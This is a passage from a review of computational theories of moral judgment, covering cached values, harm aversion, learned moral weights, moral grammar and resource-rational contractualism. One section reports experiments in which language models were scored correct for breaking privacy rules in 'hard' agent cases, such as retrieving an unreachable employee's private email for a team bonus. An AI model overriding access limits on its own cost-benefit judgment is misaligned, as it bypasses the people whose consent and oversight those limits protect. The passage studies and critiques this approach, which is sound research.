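*Q*(new) = *Q*(old) + *α* × (*r* − *Q*(old)).

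Here *Q* is the cached value, *r* is the reward and *α*, between 0 and 1, is the learning rate. The learner also treats the value of its next action as a reward, so value passes back to earlier steps. In Sotala's example, fear spreads from a snake to a zoo in the same way.

*Action, Outcome, and Value* (Cushman, 2013) illustrates the difference with a standard experiment on rats. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then feeds it until it loses interest in food, and returns it to the lever. A model-based learner would stop pressing, since pressing only produces food it no longer wants. A model-free learner would keep pressing, because the cached value of pressing is still high. Rats do one or the other depending on the conditions, which suggests that they have both mechanisms. Cushman argues that people also have both, and that many moral intuitions are cached values.

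A cached value can outlast the harm that produced it. Suppose a girl starts nursery with no feeling either way about pushing people, so the value of pushing is 0. Each time she pushes another child, the child cries and a teacher scolds her, for a combined reward of −10. With a learning rate of 0.5, the value falls to −5 after the first push, −7.5 after the second and −8.75 after the third.

Years later she visits a trampoline park, where her friends are pushing each other into a pit of foam blocks and enjoying it. If a push there is worth +2, her model-based estimate is +2 straight away, because she can see that the foam is soft. But if the situation seems similar enough to the old one, her cached value is still −8.75, and she hesitates. Three harmless pushes would raise the cached value to about −3.4, then −0.7, then 0.7. If the aversion stops her from pushing anyone, the value stays at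 −8.75 because she never has the experience that would correct it.

### Aversion to an act without its outcome

People seem to feel an aversion to performing harmful acts, even when the acts injure nobody. In a 2012 experiment by Cushman and colleagues, participants performed pretend harms, such as firing a fake gun at someone or hitting a plastic baby doll against a table. Their blood vessels constricted, a sign of aversion, although they knew that nobody would get hurt. People who only watched the same acts reacted less, and no more than when nothing seemed harmful. If the thought of an injured person had caused the reaction, the watchers should have had it too.

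Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman (2014) looked for a connection between moral judgments and reactions like the bodily response to a fake gun. They asked people how upset they would feel about stabbing a fellow actor with a stage knife, a violent act without a bad outcome, and about seeing a footballer break his leg, a bad outcome without a violent act. People who disliked performing the acts were more likely to condemn sacrificing one person to save several, even when two years separated the questionnaires. Dislike of the outcomes predicted these judgments weakly or not at all.

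Cushman applies this to the trolley cases. A model-based system compares five deaths with one and favours both pulling the lever and pushing the man. A model-free system has no access to those numbers. It assigns a negative value to pushing people, because pushing has usually led to distress or punishment, and little value to pulling levers. This revises an important part of Greene's theory, the contrast between emotion and reasoning. For Cushman, both systems process information and produce feelings, with the model-free system producing feelings about the act and the model-based system producing feelings about its outcome.

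Few people have pushed anyone off a bridge, and most of the students who disliked firing the fake gun had presumably never shot anyone. Cushman therefore allows cached values to come from watching others, from films and from instruction. This is plausible, since people who see someone else receive a shock after a signal come to fear the signal themselves. But allowing these sources also makes the theory harder to test, because a researcher can nearly always find some film or warning that might have taught the aversion.

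The same idea may explain why people judge poisoning someone more harshly than withholding the antidote. Model-free learning mostly attaches values to actions, so doing nothing has no strong value of its own. Condemning a harmful omission should therefore take more deliberate thought. In a brain-imaging study that Cushman cites, people who condemned harmful omissions more strongly showed more activity in regions associated with cognitive control. The study found no such relation for harmful actions.

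### Harm as a means

A variant of the footbridge case is harder to explain with cached values. In it, the bystander pulls a switch that opens a trapdoor under the large man, who falls and stops the trolley with his body. People judge this more harshly than diverting the trolley onto a siding where it kills a man, although in both cases the bystander moves a switch and one person dies. A learner that stored values only for bodily movements would treat the two alike. But the trapdoor plan depends on the man's death, or at least his body, to stop the trolley, while the death on the siding is a side effect.

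Cushman proposes that the brain also stores values for mental actions, such as adopting a goal. The trapdoor plan includes the subgoal "harm a person", which has led to bad outcomes in the past, while the siding plan includes only "divert the trolley", which has not.

In *Models of morality*, Crockett (2013) offers a different explanation by adding a third, Pavlovian system, which makes people approach pleasant things and draw back from unpleasant ones by reflex. Crockett proposes that this reflex can also interrupt thinking, through a process called pruning. Someone working through the consequences of an act may stop following a line of thought when it leads to a death.

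Suppose that saving five people is worth +5 and killing one is worth −1, so either act is worth +4. In the siding case, the death and the rescue lie on separate branches of the decision tree. Pruning the death leaves the rescue, so the act seems worth +5. In the trapdoor case, the rescue comes after the death on the same branch, so pruning removes both and the act seems worth 0. Real pruning would probably reduce a branch's weight instead of deleting it, but the siding act would still seem better than the trapdoor act.

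Both explanations assume that people have already worked out which event causes which and what the bystander is trying to do, but neither includes a program that extracts this from a written story.

### Trading money against another person's pain

Crockett and colleagues have also measured aversion to harming others with real payoffs. In their experiments, one participant repeatedly chooses between a smaller sum with fewer electric shocks and a larger sum with more. The participant always keeps the money. On some trials the participant takes the shocks, and on others an anonymous stranger does. Yu, Siegel and Crockett (2018), in *Modeling Morality in 3‐D*, give the model that described the choices best:

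*V* = (1 − *κ*) × Δ*m* − *κ* × Δ*s*

*P*(harmful option) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*βV*)).

Δ*m* is the extra money and Δ*s* is the number of extra shocks. The harm-aversion parameter *κ* (kappa) runs from 0, for someone who will accept any number of shocks for money, to nearly 1, for someone who will give up large sums to avoid one shock. *κ* has separate values for shocks to oneself and to the stranger. *β* sets how consistently the person chooses the higher-valued option.

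If a person is offered £6 for 4 extra shocks and has *κ* = 0.5, *V* is 3 − 2 = 1, and with *β* = 1 they accept about 73% of the time. At *κ* = 0.7, *V* is 1.8 − 2.8 = −1, and they accept about 27% of the time. The person is indifferent when the payment per shock equals *κ* / (1 − *κ*). *How peer influence shapes value computation in moral decision-making* uses two invented peers, a kind one with a *κ* of 0.8 and a harsh one with a *κ* of 0.2, who would be indifferent at 4 units of money per shock and a quarter of a unit, respectively.

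On average, people demanded more money to shock a stranger than to shock themselves. Yu and colleagues call this hyperaltruism, and note that ordinary theories of empathy do not predict it, because they assume that people care about others at most as much as about themselves. The word can mislead, because people may still choose the money more often than they spare the stranger. In an online version of the experiment with imaginary shocks, *Prosocial Behavior Is Associated With Transdiagnostic Markers of Affective Sensitivity* found that people chose the less painful option on 46% of trials when a stranger would suffer and 37% when they would suffer themselves.

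Because *κ* is an exchange rate between money and pain, a high value could mean either that the stranger's pain feels worse or that money earned from it feels less valuable. Brain scans supported the second explanation. The more hyperaltruistic a person was, the less the dorsal striatum, a region involved in valuing rewards, responded to money earned by shocking the stranger compared with money earned by shocking oneself. No region showed a matching pattern for pain.

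A version of the model that also accounts for loss aversion correctly predicted 84% and 85% of choices in the two studies of *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*. But the parameter is less stable than this accuracy suggests. *Oxytocin restores context-specific hyperaltruistic preference* found that the extra concern for the stranger disappeared when participants chose between losing more money and causing more pain. This makes sense if people dislike profiting from harm, since avoiding a loss may not feel like a profit.

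Judgments of other people's choices depended on similar quantities. Participants blamed a decider more when the choice caused more shocks and less when it earned the decider more money, so profit partly excused the harm. The equation does not explain how anyone came to have their particular *κ*, or where the sentiment came from. One clue is that people relied more on model-free learning when their choices could hurt someone else than when they could hurt only themselves (Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues, *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others*).

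### Learning whether to follow rules

People might also learn a general way of making moral decisions. In *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2025) gave participants 13 dilemmas based on historical events. In one, a ferry is sinking and a man frozen with fear is blocking the only ladder. Cost-benefit reasoning favours pushing him off so the people below can escape, while the rule against killing forbids it.

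After each choice, participants read what happened. For one group, cost-benefit choices always turned out well, so pushing the man saved everyone below. For the other, following the rule always did. If they left the man alone, he soon fell by himself and the others escaped, but if they pushed him, his foot caught the ladder and pulled it down, and everyone drowned.

In the first experiment, when cost-benefit choices worked, the share of people making them rose from 51.8% in the first dilemma to 68.2% in the last. When following moral rules worked, that share fell from 55.7% to 44.3%. The rule required action in some dilemmas and inaction in others, so learning to answer "yes" could not by itself explain this result.

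In one of their models, Maier and colleagues apply the earlier learning equation to strategies instead of acts. The reward is the participant's rating of the outcome, divided by 100 so that it lies between −1 and 1. Suppose cost-benefit reasoning and rule-following both start with a value of 0, and the learning rate is 0.3. If the participant makes a choice by cost-benefit reasoning and rates the outcome +60, the value of cost-benefit reasoning rises to 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. The participant then becomes slightly more likely to use it in the next dilemma, whatever that dilemma is about.

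Many participants seemed to learn about strategies. In the second experiment, models that learn about strategies best described 89% of people in the group where cost-benefit reasoning worked, but only 28% in the group where following rules worked. Most people in the rules group were best described by a model that learns whether acting or not acting tends to turn out well. To explain the difference, Maier and colleagues suggest that cost-benefit reasoning is a single strategy, whereas a person can learn to trust one rule, such as "tell the truth", without learning to trust another, such as "do not kill".

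Participants applied what they had learned to other decisions. In the same experiment, they divided £200 between a charity that promotes deliberately infecting volunteers to speed up vaccine research and one that funds conventional research. Those for whom cost-benefit reasoning had worked gave the first charity £97.70 on average, while the others gave it £86.73. Across all participants, the effect on donations was small, and it was not statistically significant in a larger experiment, but it was clear among people whose choices showed strategy learning. The effect also appeared about two hours later in what looked like an unrelated study by different researchers.

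These results concern choices more than intuitions. The training changed participants' ratings of how right an act was less than it changed their choices, and in some experiments it did not reliably change the ratings. It also had no detectable effect on how bad people felt about imagining firing a prop gun at someone. Thirteen stories may be too few to alter an aversion that took years to form, or people may have changed their minds about what works without changing how they feel.

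Maier and colleagues found little sign of model-free learning, but their task was not designed to detect it. In *Disentangling Model-Based and Model-Free Moral Learning*, Tahmasebi, Maier and colleagues (2025) designed a task to do so. Each of 130 people played 125 rounds. In each round, they chose to send a runaway wagon either towards a colleague or towards a city's reservoir, where it could cause a disease that would kill about two people. In 30% of rounds, a computer error sent the wagon the other way.

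The errors make it possible to tell the two kinds of learning apart. Suppose a participant chooses the reservoir, but an error sends the wagon towards the colleague, who escapes. A model-free learner would then be more likely to choose the reservoir again. A model-based learner would realise that the good outcome came from the other track and be more likely to choose that one. In rounds without an error, people repeated their choice 90.2% of the time after a good outcome and 87.0% after a bad one. In rounds with an error, the figures were 88.6% and 88.7%, as if the two tendencies had cancelled out. When Tahmasebi and colleagues fitted a mixture of both kinds of learning, the model-based part had an average weight of 45%. Since every round used the same dilemma, some participants may just have been learning which track to choose.

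### Learning whose welfare counts

A person who weighs costs and benefits still has to decide how much each person's costs count. Spiteri, Maier and Lieder (2026), in *A computational theory of learning moral weights*, propose that people learn these moral weights by reinforcement too. The weight on strangers goes up when taking a stranger's welfare into account leads to a better result than expected, and goes down when the result is worse.

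Spiteri and colleagues simulated agents in markets, which reward cooperating with strangers, and in settings that reward exploiting strangers. The results reproduced two patterns that link markets with generosity. People in small-scale societies that trade more tend to offer more in the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum and the other has no say. Across 188 Italian municipalities, people return more lost letters in places more involved in markets. The simulation shows that the proposed mechanism is enough to produce these patterns, but not that it produced them in real societies. Trading societies may also differ in their laws, religion or wealth, which could contribute to the patterns.

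If rewards determine how much weight people give others, people should come to care least about those they can treat well or badly without consequences for themselves. Attention may partly correct for this. According to *Learning How to Make Moral Decisions* (2026), UC Irvine's summary of a talk by Lieder, people learn to give distant others more weight when they attend to how their own past actions affected those others.

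In *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017) explain moral weights without relying on reward. They ask how a child who sees only a few decisions by a few adults can learn to judge how strangers should treat each other in situations she has never seen. They propose that she learns a weighted set of abstract principles about whose interests count, such as her relatives', her own group's or everyone's.

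The weights enter into recursive utilities, which means that one person's utility can include another's, which may include a third person's in turn. In a simplified form,

*U*(*i*) = *R*(*i*) + sum of *w*(*i*, *j*) × *U*(*j*) over the other people *j*,

where *R*(*i*) is person *i*'s own welfare and *w*(*i*, *j*) is the weight that *i* gives to *j*. Suppose that Anna gives her brother Ben a weight of 0.4, and Ben gives his neighbour Carla 0.5. Ben's utility is then *R*(Ben) + 0.5 × *R*(Carla), and Anna's is *R*(Anna) + 0.4 × *R*(Ben) + 0.2 × *R*(Carla). Anna has a reason to help Carla, whom she may never have met, because Ben cares about her.

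The child cannot see these weights, so she infers them from what people do. Suppose she thinks her father is equally likely to give strangers a high weight or a low one. She expects a father with a high weight to stop and help a stranded driver 80% of the time, and one with a low weight 20% of the time. If he stops, the probability of a high weight rises from 0.5 to 0.8 by Bayes' rule. If he later makes a similar sacrifice to help a different stranger, it rises to about 0.94. She can learn a lot from a few observations because both cases are evidence about the same principle, even though the two strangers have nothing in common. The inference is hierarchical when she also uses what she learns about one adult to form expectations about others in the society.

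A learner who knows her father's values need not share them. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest two motives for adopting or changing values. In external alignment, a learner moves her weights towards those of people she cares about. In internal alignment, she adjusts her principles to fit her feelings about particular people. For example, someone who gives foreigners little weight may become close friends with a foreign colleague. She then cares about this friend more than her principles imply, so she raises the weight she gives to foreigners in general.

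External alignment alone would tend to average out a society's values over generations. Internal alignment can introduce values that few people held before, and Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues use it to explain rapid changes such as the growing acceptance of same-sex marriage. They explore these dynamics in simulations, which show how such changes could happen but do not measure how much of any actual change came from friendship or family ties.

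### Two rivals: an innate grammar and remembered stories

The legal scholar John Mikhail gives learning a smaller role. His theory of universal moral grammar, set out in a 2007 article of that name, borrows from Noam Chomsky's view that children can learn a language only because they already have its basic principles. On this theory, the mind first turns a description of a situation into a structure by putting the events in order, working out what caused what, marking the effects on people as good or bad, and inferring which effects the agent intended. It then applies rules that resemble legal ones, such as a prohibition on intentional battery and the principle of double effect, which permits some harmful side effects if the good achieved is great enough.

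In Mikhail's account, dropping the man through the trapdoor is battery intended as a means, while the death on the siding is a foreseen side effect. Mikhail argues that the principles behind this distinction are partly innate, because even young children distinguish intended harm from accidents, and adults apply principles that they cannot state and that nobody taught them.

Crockett accepts that people build a structure of this kind but objects that the theory does not explain how the brain assigns values to acts and outcomes or combines them into a verdict. The theory also has difficulty explaining degrees of approval. A rule that forbids intentional battery gives the same answer every time, yet some people approve of pushing the man and others do not. Mikhail could attribute the split to other influences on people's answers, but he would need a theory of those influences to predict its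 size. The dispute over innateness is narrower than it looks, because Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues treat the capacity and inclination to give others some weight as innate and attribute the size of the weights to culture.

MoralDM, a program that Morteza Dehghani and colleagues presented in 2008, judges moral dilemmas partly by comparing them with solved cases. It first converts a dilemma in simplified English into logical statements. One part then compares the utilities of the options, but gives less weight to numbers when an option violates a protected value, one that people refuse to trade for ordinary benefits. Another part searches a library of solved cases for one with a similar structure. Suppose the library contains a captain who refuses to throw a passenger overboard to keep a lifeboat afloat. In the footbridge dilemma, the program can match the captain with the bystander, the passenger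 with the large man, and throwing overboard with pushing. It then carries over the captain's refusal to the bystander.

If people judge new cases by analogy to stories they know, people who know different stories should reach different verdicts. In 2009 Dehghani and colleagues reported that Iranians' choices in a dilemma depended on whether it shared the structure of a story well known in Iran. This supports a role for analogy, though a famous story may also teach a general rule that people apply without recalling the story.

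### Which data separate the accounts

Footbridge verdicts alone cannot distinguish these accounts, because cached values, the moral grammar and a suitable library of stories can all produce them. Pretend harm is more informative because firing a fake gun is not battery, so the grammar does not explain the shooter's discomfort, while a cached value does. The trapdoor case, however, is evidence against any learner that stores values only for movements.

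Cushman suggests a test that could distinguish the theories. Someone could push the man off the bridge with their hands, the usual way to shove someone, or with their buttocks. Both are intentional battery, so under the grammar they should seem equally wrong. If condemnation comes from a history of bad outcomes, pushing with the hands should seem worse, even if the contact and force are the same.

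Evidence that experience alters moral judgment would favour the learning accounts, but there is less of it than one might expect. Ayars (2016) objects that few studies show people with different histories of reward and punishment making different moral judgments, and that people learn to avoid many things, such as a hot stove, without thinking them wrong. Experiments by Maier and colleagues partly answer the first objection, though mainly for choices rather than judgments. In *Moral decision-making ‘on the fly’*, participants needed no more than 30 rounds of feedback to learn arbitrary new rules about which behaviour counted as moral, and they still applied the rules after the feedback stopped. However, they may have learned only what the experimenter would mark as correct, much as one learns the rules of a card game.

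Psychopathy provides evidence about whether moral intuitions are learned. The psychologist James Blair proposed that children learn not to hit because they find the victim's distress unpleasant. Cushman notes that psychopaths react less than other people to signs of distress and are worse at learning to avoid actions with unpleasant results. Both deficits would weaken the learning that Blair describes. They do not rule out innate principles, since someone could know that hitting is wrong and not be moved by it.

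The two accounts of moral weights make opposite predictions about how a child responds to seeing kindness go unrepaid. Suppose a boy sees his mother lend money to a stranger, who never pays it back. If he learns from outcomes, including other people's, he should give strangers less weight. If he infers his mother's values from her choice and adopts them because he loves her, he should give strangers more weight. An experimenter could vary whether the stranger repays the loan while keeping the mother's choice the same, and then ask the boy how much a stranger deserves.

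## Can imagined agreement explain when people follow rules and when they break them?

A customer who receives the wrong coffee can usually go straight back to the front of the queue, but a customer who is in a hurry cannot. A learned aversion to queue-jumping does not explain why people treat them differently, because both would break the same rule to save the same few minutes. *Resource-rational contractualism* (Levine, Chater and colleagues, first published online in 2024) explains the difference by what people would agree to. A queue spreads waiting and coffee evenly. The customer with the wrong drink has already waited for the right one, but the hurried customer wants to be served without waiting.

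The theory borrows from contractualism, the philosophical view that an act is right if it fits an agreement rational people would accept. Levine and colleagues use this idea to describe how people make moral judgments. On their account, the ideal judgment is the one that the people affected would reach if they could bargain with full information and unlimited time. Since they rarely can, people rely on simpler methods that usually come close. The theory calls this "resource-rational" because it makes the best use of limited time, information and mental effort.

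### What rational bargainers would agree to

Levine and colleagues use the Nash bargaining solution, proposed by the mathematician John Nash in 1950, to work out what bargainers would accept. Each person's gain is how much more they get with the agreement than they would get without one. The solution is the agreement that makes the product of these gains as large as possible.

Suppose two people must divide ten tokens and get nothing if they fail to agree. Each token is worth $1 to the first person and $2 to the second.

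| Tokens (first / second person) | First person's gain | Second person's gain | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 10 | $0 | $20 | $20 | 0 |
| 2 / 8 | $2 | $16 | $18 | 32 |
| 5 / 5 | $5 | $10 | $15 | 50 |
| 8 / 2 | $8 | $4 | $12 | 32 |

A simple utilitarian would give everything to the second person, because that produces the largest sum, $20. But the first person would then get nothing and have no reason to agree. The product is largest when each takes five tokens, which Levine and colleagues think is closer to most people's idea of a fair split. If the second person valued tokens at $4 instead of $2, every product in the table would double and the equal split would still have the largest.

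How well each person would do without a deal does change the split. Suppose two people are dividing $10, and one of them will get $4 from somebody else if the talks fail. If the other person takes *x* dollars, the product of their gains is *x* × (10 − *x* − 4), which is largest when *x* is 3. The person with the alternative leaves with $7. Economists call this advantage bargaining power, and it is why workers who can easily find other jobs get better offers.

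Levine and colleagues cite experiments in which people who divided resources together settled on splits close to Nash's solution and considered them fair. They use his solution only as an example, since economists have proposed others.

### Cheaper ways to reach an agreement

People can save effort by imagining a negotiation or reusing the result of an earlier one. They can also agree on something that covers many cases, such as a rule or a set of moral weights. Combining these options gives nine methods.

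| What the agreement covers | People negotiate | Someone imagines the negotiation | Someone reuses an earlier agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single case | Two friends settle how to split a taxi fare | A man asks himself whether his colleague would let him take one of her granola bars (virtual bargaining) | A student expects no penalty for lateness because the professor ignored it last time |
| How much each person's welfare counts | A health agency debates how to share out a limited budget | A manager considers whether an employee will feel undervalued | Parents give each child an equal share of dessert, as they always have |
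| A rule | Fishermen agree on limits for their fishery | A walker asks what would happen if everyone felt free to drop litter (universalization) | A swimmer assumes that a new pool has the same rules as the old one |

In this account, utilitarian and deontological thinking are both shortcuts to an agreement, whereas Greene's dual-process theory sets them against each other. Someone who adds up weighted costs and benefits is using the shortcut in the middle row, and someone who refuses to break a promise is using the one in the bottom row. A stored rule resembles the cached values of model-free learning, but it summarises past agreements instead of past rewards.

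The theory predicts that people will set a stored rule aside when the situation is unusual, when a lot is at stake, or when they expect to do better by renegotiating. It also predicts that people will find exceptions more easily if they know what the rule is for. Levine and colleagues imagine a traveller in a village where anyone can take unlimited water from the near well. From the far well, each person may take one bucket a week, or one a day if pregnant or sick. The traveller can infer that the far water is scarce and probably cleaner. She might guess that the villagers would allow an extra bucket for a newborn baby, though no rule mentions this.

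### "What if everyone felt free to do that?"

People often object to littering or not voting by asking what would happen if everybody did it. *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (2020) proposes asking instead what would happen if everyone felt free to do it. Taken literally, the first question would make it wrong to be a dentist, because a society of only dentists would collapse. The second avoids this problem because everyone already feels free to become a dentist and few people want to.

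In this version, let *n* be the number of people who would perform an act if they thought it permissible, and let *U*(*n*) be the total utility if they all did. The model predicts that people will tend to judge the act wrong when *U*(*n*) < *U*(0), meaning that the result would be worse than if nobody did it.

The experiments used a story about a lake where someone is considering a new, more effective fishing hook. A few of these hooks do no damage, but the fish population collapses if too many people use them. Suppose the lake can support five hooks. If only two anglers want one, the theory predicts that people will accept its use. If twelve want one, the theory predicts that people will object even to the first angler who tries it, although a single hook still does no damage.

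*Contractualist Moral Cognition* (Le Pargneux, 2025), a review of this research, reports that adults' judgments depended on the number of interested people, whether there was a threshold, and how its effects would fall on everyone using the lake. Models based on rules, outcomes or existing norms could not account for all three. Children aged 4 to 11 were also sensitive to the number of interested people.

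A study of queue-jumping gives weaker support. Participants imagined waiting at a deli, an airport or a single-person bathroom, judged whether somebody could cut in, and answered questions about the consequences. Their judgments were most closely related to their answers about how bad it would be if such queue-jumping were always allowed. But people may expect worse consequences from an act because they already think it is wrong.

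### Bargaining with someone who is not there

Universalization suits acts that are harmless unless many people do them, while virtual bargaining deals with a single act that affects a particular person. For example, a doctor who operates on an unconscious crash victim relies on the assumption that the patient would consent.

In the main experiments, a stranger offers a man a sum such as $1 million to paint his neighbour's house blue while the neighbour is away and can't be reached. A simple property rule forbids this, but many participants thought the man could accept if the sum was large enough to compensate the neighbour. They were more willing to allow it when the story described the neighbour as reasonable. They also thought it best for the man to share the money with the neighbour, rather than give it to charity or to the victim of a similar act elsewhere.

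A model that estimated what the neighbour would accept explained these judgments better than models based on utilities or simple rules. The preference for paying the neighbour is the most informative result, because a charity might do more good with the money. A more elaborate rule, such as "compensate anyone whose property you damage", would also predict this preference, but it would not predict that the neighbour's temperament matters.

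Le Pargneux and colleagues found a similar pattern with real incentives. In their game, a player could destroy another player's lottery ticket without permission, which released extra tickets. Most participants thought the morally best choice was to destroy the ticket and split the extra ones with its owner. The alternatives were to leave the ticket alone, keep everything, or give a third player extra tickets of higher value.

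In another game, two players had to coordinate, without talking, on which of them would press a button, and the rewards were unequal. On some rounds, the colour of a dice roll gave them an obvious way to decide. Observers judged the same move more harshly if it went against the dice than if there was no dice result. Neither player had promised anything, so their obligation seems to have come from an agreement they could have expected each other to make.

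Le Pargneux separates "fully-fledged" bargaining, in which people imagine a conversation with offers and counter-offers, from a "minimal" kind, in which someone simply thinks of a mutually beneficial outcome and acts on it. The fully-fledged kind is probably rare, and these experiments support only the minimal kind. Minimal bargaining is a weaker claim and is harder to tell apart from a quick intuition about fairness.

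### Letting an AI system choose its method

A person who could always bargain in imagination would still need to know when it was worth the effort. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, offer a formula for AI systems that face the same choice. The system should pick the method *m* with the highest value of

E[Δ*u*₁ × Δ*u*₂ × … × Δ*u*_N − *C*(*m*)].

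Each Δ*u* is one person's gain from the arrangement the method produces, compared with no cooperation. *C* represents the resources the method uses, including computing time and the effort of asking people what they want. The expected value, E, allows for the system's uncertainty about people's preferences.

Suppose a rule gives eight of the ten tokens to the second person because she found them. The product is 32, and subtracting 1 for applying the rule leaves a score of 31. Simulating a negotiation leads to the equal split, which has a product of 50, but subtracting 25 for the simulation leaves a score of 25, so the system follows the rule. If every token were worth ten times as much to both people, the products would be 3,200 and 5,000, and simulating would score higher.

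However, the formula's choice of method depends on the units used to measure people's gains. The products would also rise to 3,200 and 5,000 if the designer recorded the second person's gains in cents, and the system would switch methods although nothing at stake had changed. Nash's solution avoids this because a change of units multiplies every product equally, but the formula also subtracts a cost that doesn't change with them. A designer would therefore need a common scale for people's gains and the system's costs. The formula also needs a condition that nobody ends up worse off, because two losses multiply to a positive number. Levine and colleagues present the formula as one possible formalisation and leave the detailed modelling of costs and accuracy to later work.

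Their experiment tested four language models (DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini) rather than calculating the formula. They gave the models different instructions for solving moral cases: answer without further guidance, apply obvious rules, simulate a bargain, or choose between rules and bargaining. When choosing, the models were to use a rule if the case was ordinary or the stakes were low, and to bargain otherwise.

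After developing the instructions on 130 cases, Levine and colleagues tested them on 240 more about AI agents. In one of the 120 hard cases, an assistant needs a work email from the private archive of an employee, Chloe, who can't be reached. Retrieving it would give the whole team, including Chloe, a $1.2 million bonus pool and two years of job security. In one of the 120 easy cases, an assistant could save its director about 15 minutes by opening a colleague's confidential genetic data.

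With all the instructions, the models were nearly perfect on the easy cases. On the hard ones, models told to follow rules produced little text but were often wrong. Models told to simulate bargaining were nearly always right but produced the most text. Letting the model choose kept accuracy high with an intermediate amount of text, and helped o4-mini, the smallest model, the most. With no guidance, the models were reasonably accurate and very brief, but did noticeably worse on the hard cases.

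"Right" here means consistent with the theory. Levine and colleagues scored answers as correct if they broke the rule in hard cases and kept it in easy ones. They also told the bargaining models to treat the bargain as the moral answer and ignore other ideas about morality. A program that only compared the size of the shared gain with the harm could have scored just as well. Nobody asked people in Chloe's position whether they would agree. The experiment therefore shows that models can save effort by choosing a method, but it doesn't show that their answers match people's judgments.

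### Does effort decide which method people use?

In June 2026 the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published 27 commentaries on the theory. In *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism*, Kardos argues that computational capacity alone does not determine which process people use, pointing to inconsistent decisions, people's preferences among kinds of judgment, and the persistence of model-free decisions.

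The experiments on virtual bargaining give this objection some support. Trujillo and colleagues varied the stakes in the story about the neighbour and fitted a model that could switch between rules and bargaining. About a third of participants switched, as the theory predicts. Another third used only rules, and the rest used only bargaining. Perhaps some people find it harder than others to imagine other people's answers. If so, those who stuck to rules should also do worse when asked to predict what a neighbour would accept.

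The trolley cases pose a further difficulty. If everyone knows their position, the person who would die has no reason to agree to either pulling the lever or pushing someone off the footbridge. If nobody knows which of the six they will be, acting cuts each person's risk of death from five in six to one in six, so everyone should agree to both. Either way, imagined agreement gives the same answer in both cases, whereas people approve of pulling the lever much more often. A stored rule against pushing people could explain the difference. But the footbridge case is unusual and lives are at stake, and the theory predicts that people will look beyond stored rules under those conditions.

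People may also misjudge what others would agree to. Mullen and Bauman (2026), in *Justice, egocentrism, and resource-rational contractualism*, cite research showing that negotiators overestimate how fair their own position is and how far others will agree with it. A man who wants the stranger's million may conclude too quickly that his neighbour would not mind. A descriptive model could include this bias, but it would then predict what people think others would accept, which may be far from a fair bargain. Mullen and Bauman add that when a procedure is fair, people often accept an outcome they would otherwise reject, and a list of gains leaves out the procedure.

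### People with nothing to bargain with

A worker with no other way to earn a living may accept a very low wage in terrible conditions. Both sides gain from the deal, and the Nash solution favours the employer, yet many people think the arrangement is wrong. Levine and colleagues raise this case. They reply that many people are also drawn to the opposite view that any deal is acceptable if both sides agree to it, and that the theory explains this part of moral thinking well.

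Le Pargneux describes five experiments in which participants' moral judgments consistently favoured whoever had more bargaining power. The experiments used 12 everyday scenarios, such as two colleagues in a taxi deciding whom to drop off first. The characters differed only in how much they stood to gain, or in what they could do if they failed to agree. But in *Rational contractualist solutions are not perceived as moral*, Malter and Metcalfe asked people directly about two scenarios with a "rational" solution that favoured the stronger party. In one, over 80% called the outcome immoral, and in the other a plurality did. The theory therefore needs to predict when bargaining power will influence people's moral judgments and when people will object to it.

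In *The missing moral content in contractarian models*, Rompikuntla and Shivnekar trace the problem to the merging of two philosophical traditions, one in which self-interested people make whatever deal they can and another in which people look for terms they can justify to each other. They argue that judgments about unequal relationships depend on standards of fairness that go beyond strategic self-interest.

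People care about some beings that cannot bargain. A cow cannot refuse a deal, and people living in the twenty-third century cannot offer us anything in return for a stable climate. In *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism*, Lloyd argues that resource-rational contractualism struggles to explain more ordinary judgments than its proponents acknowledge, including those about animals and people not yet born.

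Levine and colleagues had already conceded part of this, saying that evolution, rather than agreement, probably explains why parents feel bound to care for an infant, who has almost no bargaining power. They suggest three ways to extend their account to other cases. People may apply a familiar agreement too widely, as when a shopkeeper treats a tourist as courteously as a regular customer. They may be generous to the powerless so that they look like good partners to everyone else. Or they may imagine an agreement made behind a "veil of ignorance", the philosopher John Rawls's term for not knowing what position one will occupy.

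These extensions are plausible, but they make the theory harder to refute. Favouring the stronger party can be explained as tracking bargaining power, and favouring the weaker one as overgeneralising, protecting a reputation or reasoning behind a veil. Experiments could try to separate these explanations. If concern for the weaker party comes from reputation, it should shrink when nobody is watching. If it comes from overgeneralising, it should shrink once people notice that the other person can never repay them. Levine and colleagues reply to the commentaries in *Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism* (2026), where they accept that the commentaries help clarify the theory's limitations and use them to revise it.

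### Has the fixed objective come back?

Researchers use the Nash product as a standard for working out what a person's rule approximates, and surveys could show that it is the wrong standard. The psychological theory does not require anyone to maximise this product, and a woman who keeps a promise may never think about gains.

It is hard, though, to show that a rule approximates one ideal rather than another. A ban on theft helps people reach agreements, but it may also increase total welfare. Lieder, Cheung and Maier argue in *What is Morality for?* that other moral theories can be combined with limited resources in the same way. Researchers can decide between the ideals only in cases where the ideals diverge, such as the ten tokens or the choice between paying the neighbour and giving to charity.

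The proposal for AI brings back a fixed objective. Levine and colleagues call their formula an objective function, and the system they describe would choose whatever method scores highest on it. The formula multiplies people's gains instead of adding them as Jeremy, the utilitarian program, does, and it also penalizes methods that need more computation. People's preferences are inputs to the formula, so the recommended act can change when they do, but the way of combining them stays the same.

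Designers would also have to decide who counts as a party to the bargain and what each person would have without it. If they left out animals, the simulated negotiation could not add them. If they took present wages as the starting point, an exploited worker would bargain from the low wage they already had. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that the objective could be something else, such as total benefit or principles that nobody could reasonably reject. The formula does not determine which objective to use, though evidence about how people judge can inform that choice.

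## How are moral judgments elicited from scenarios, and how reliable are the answers?

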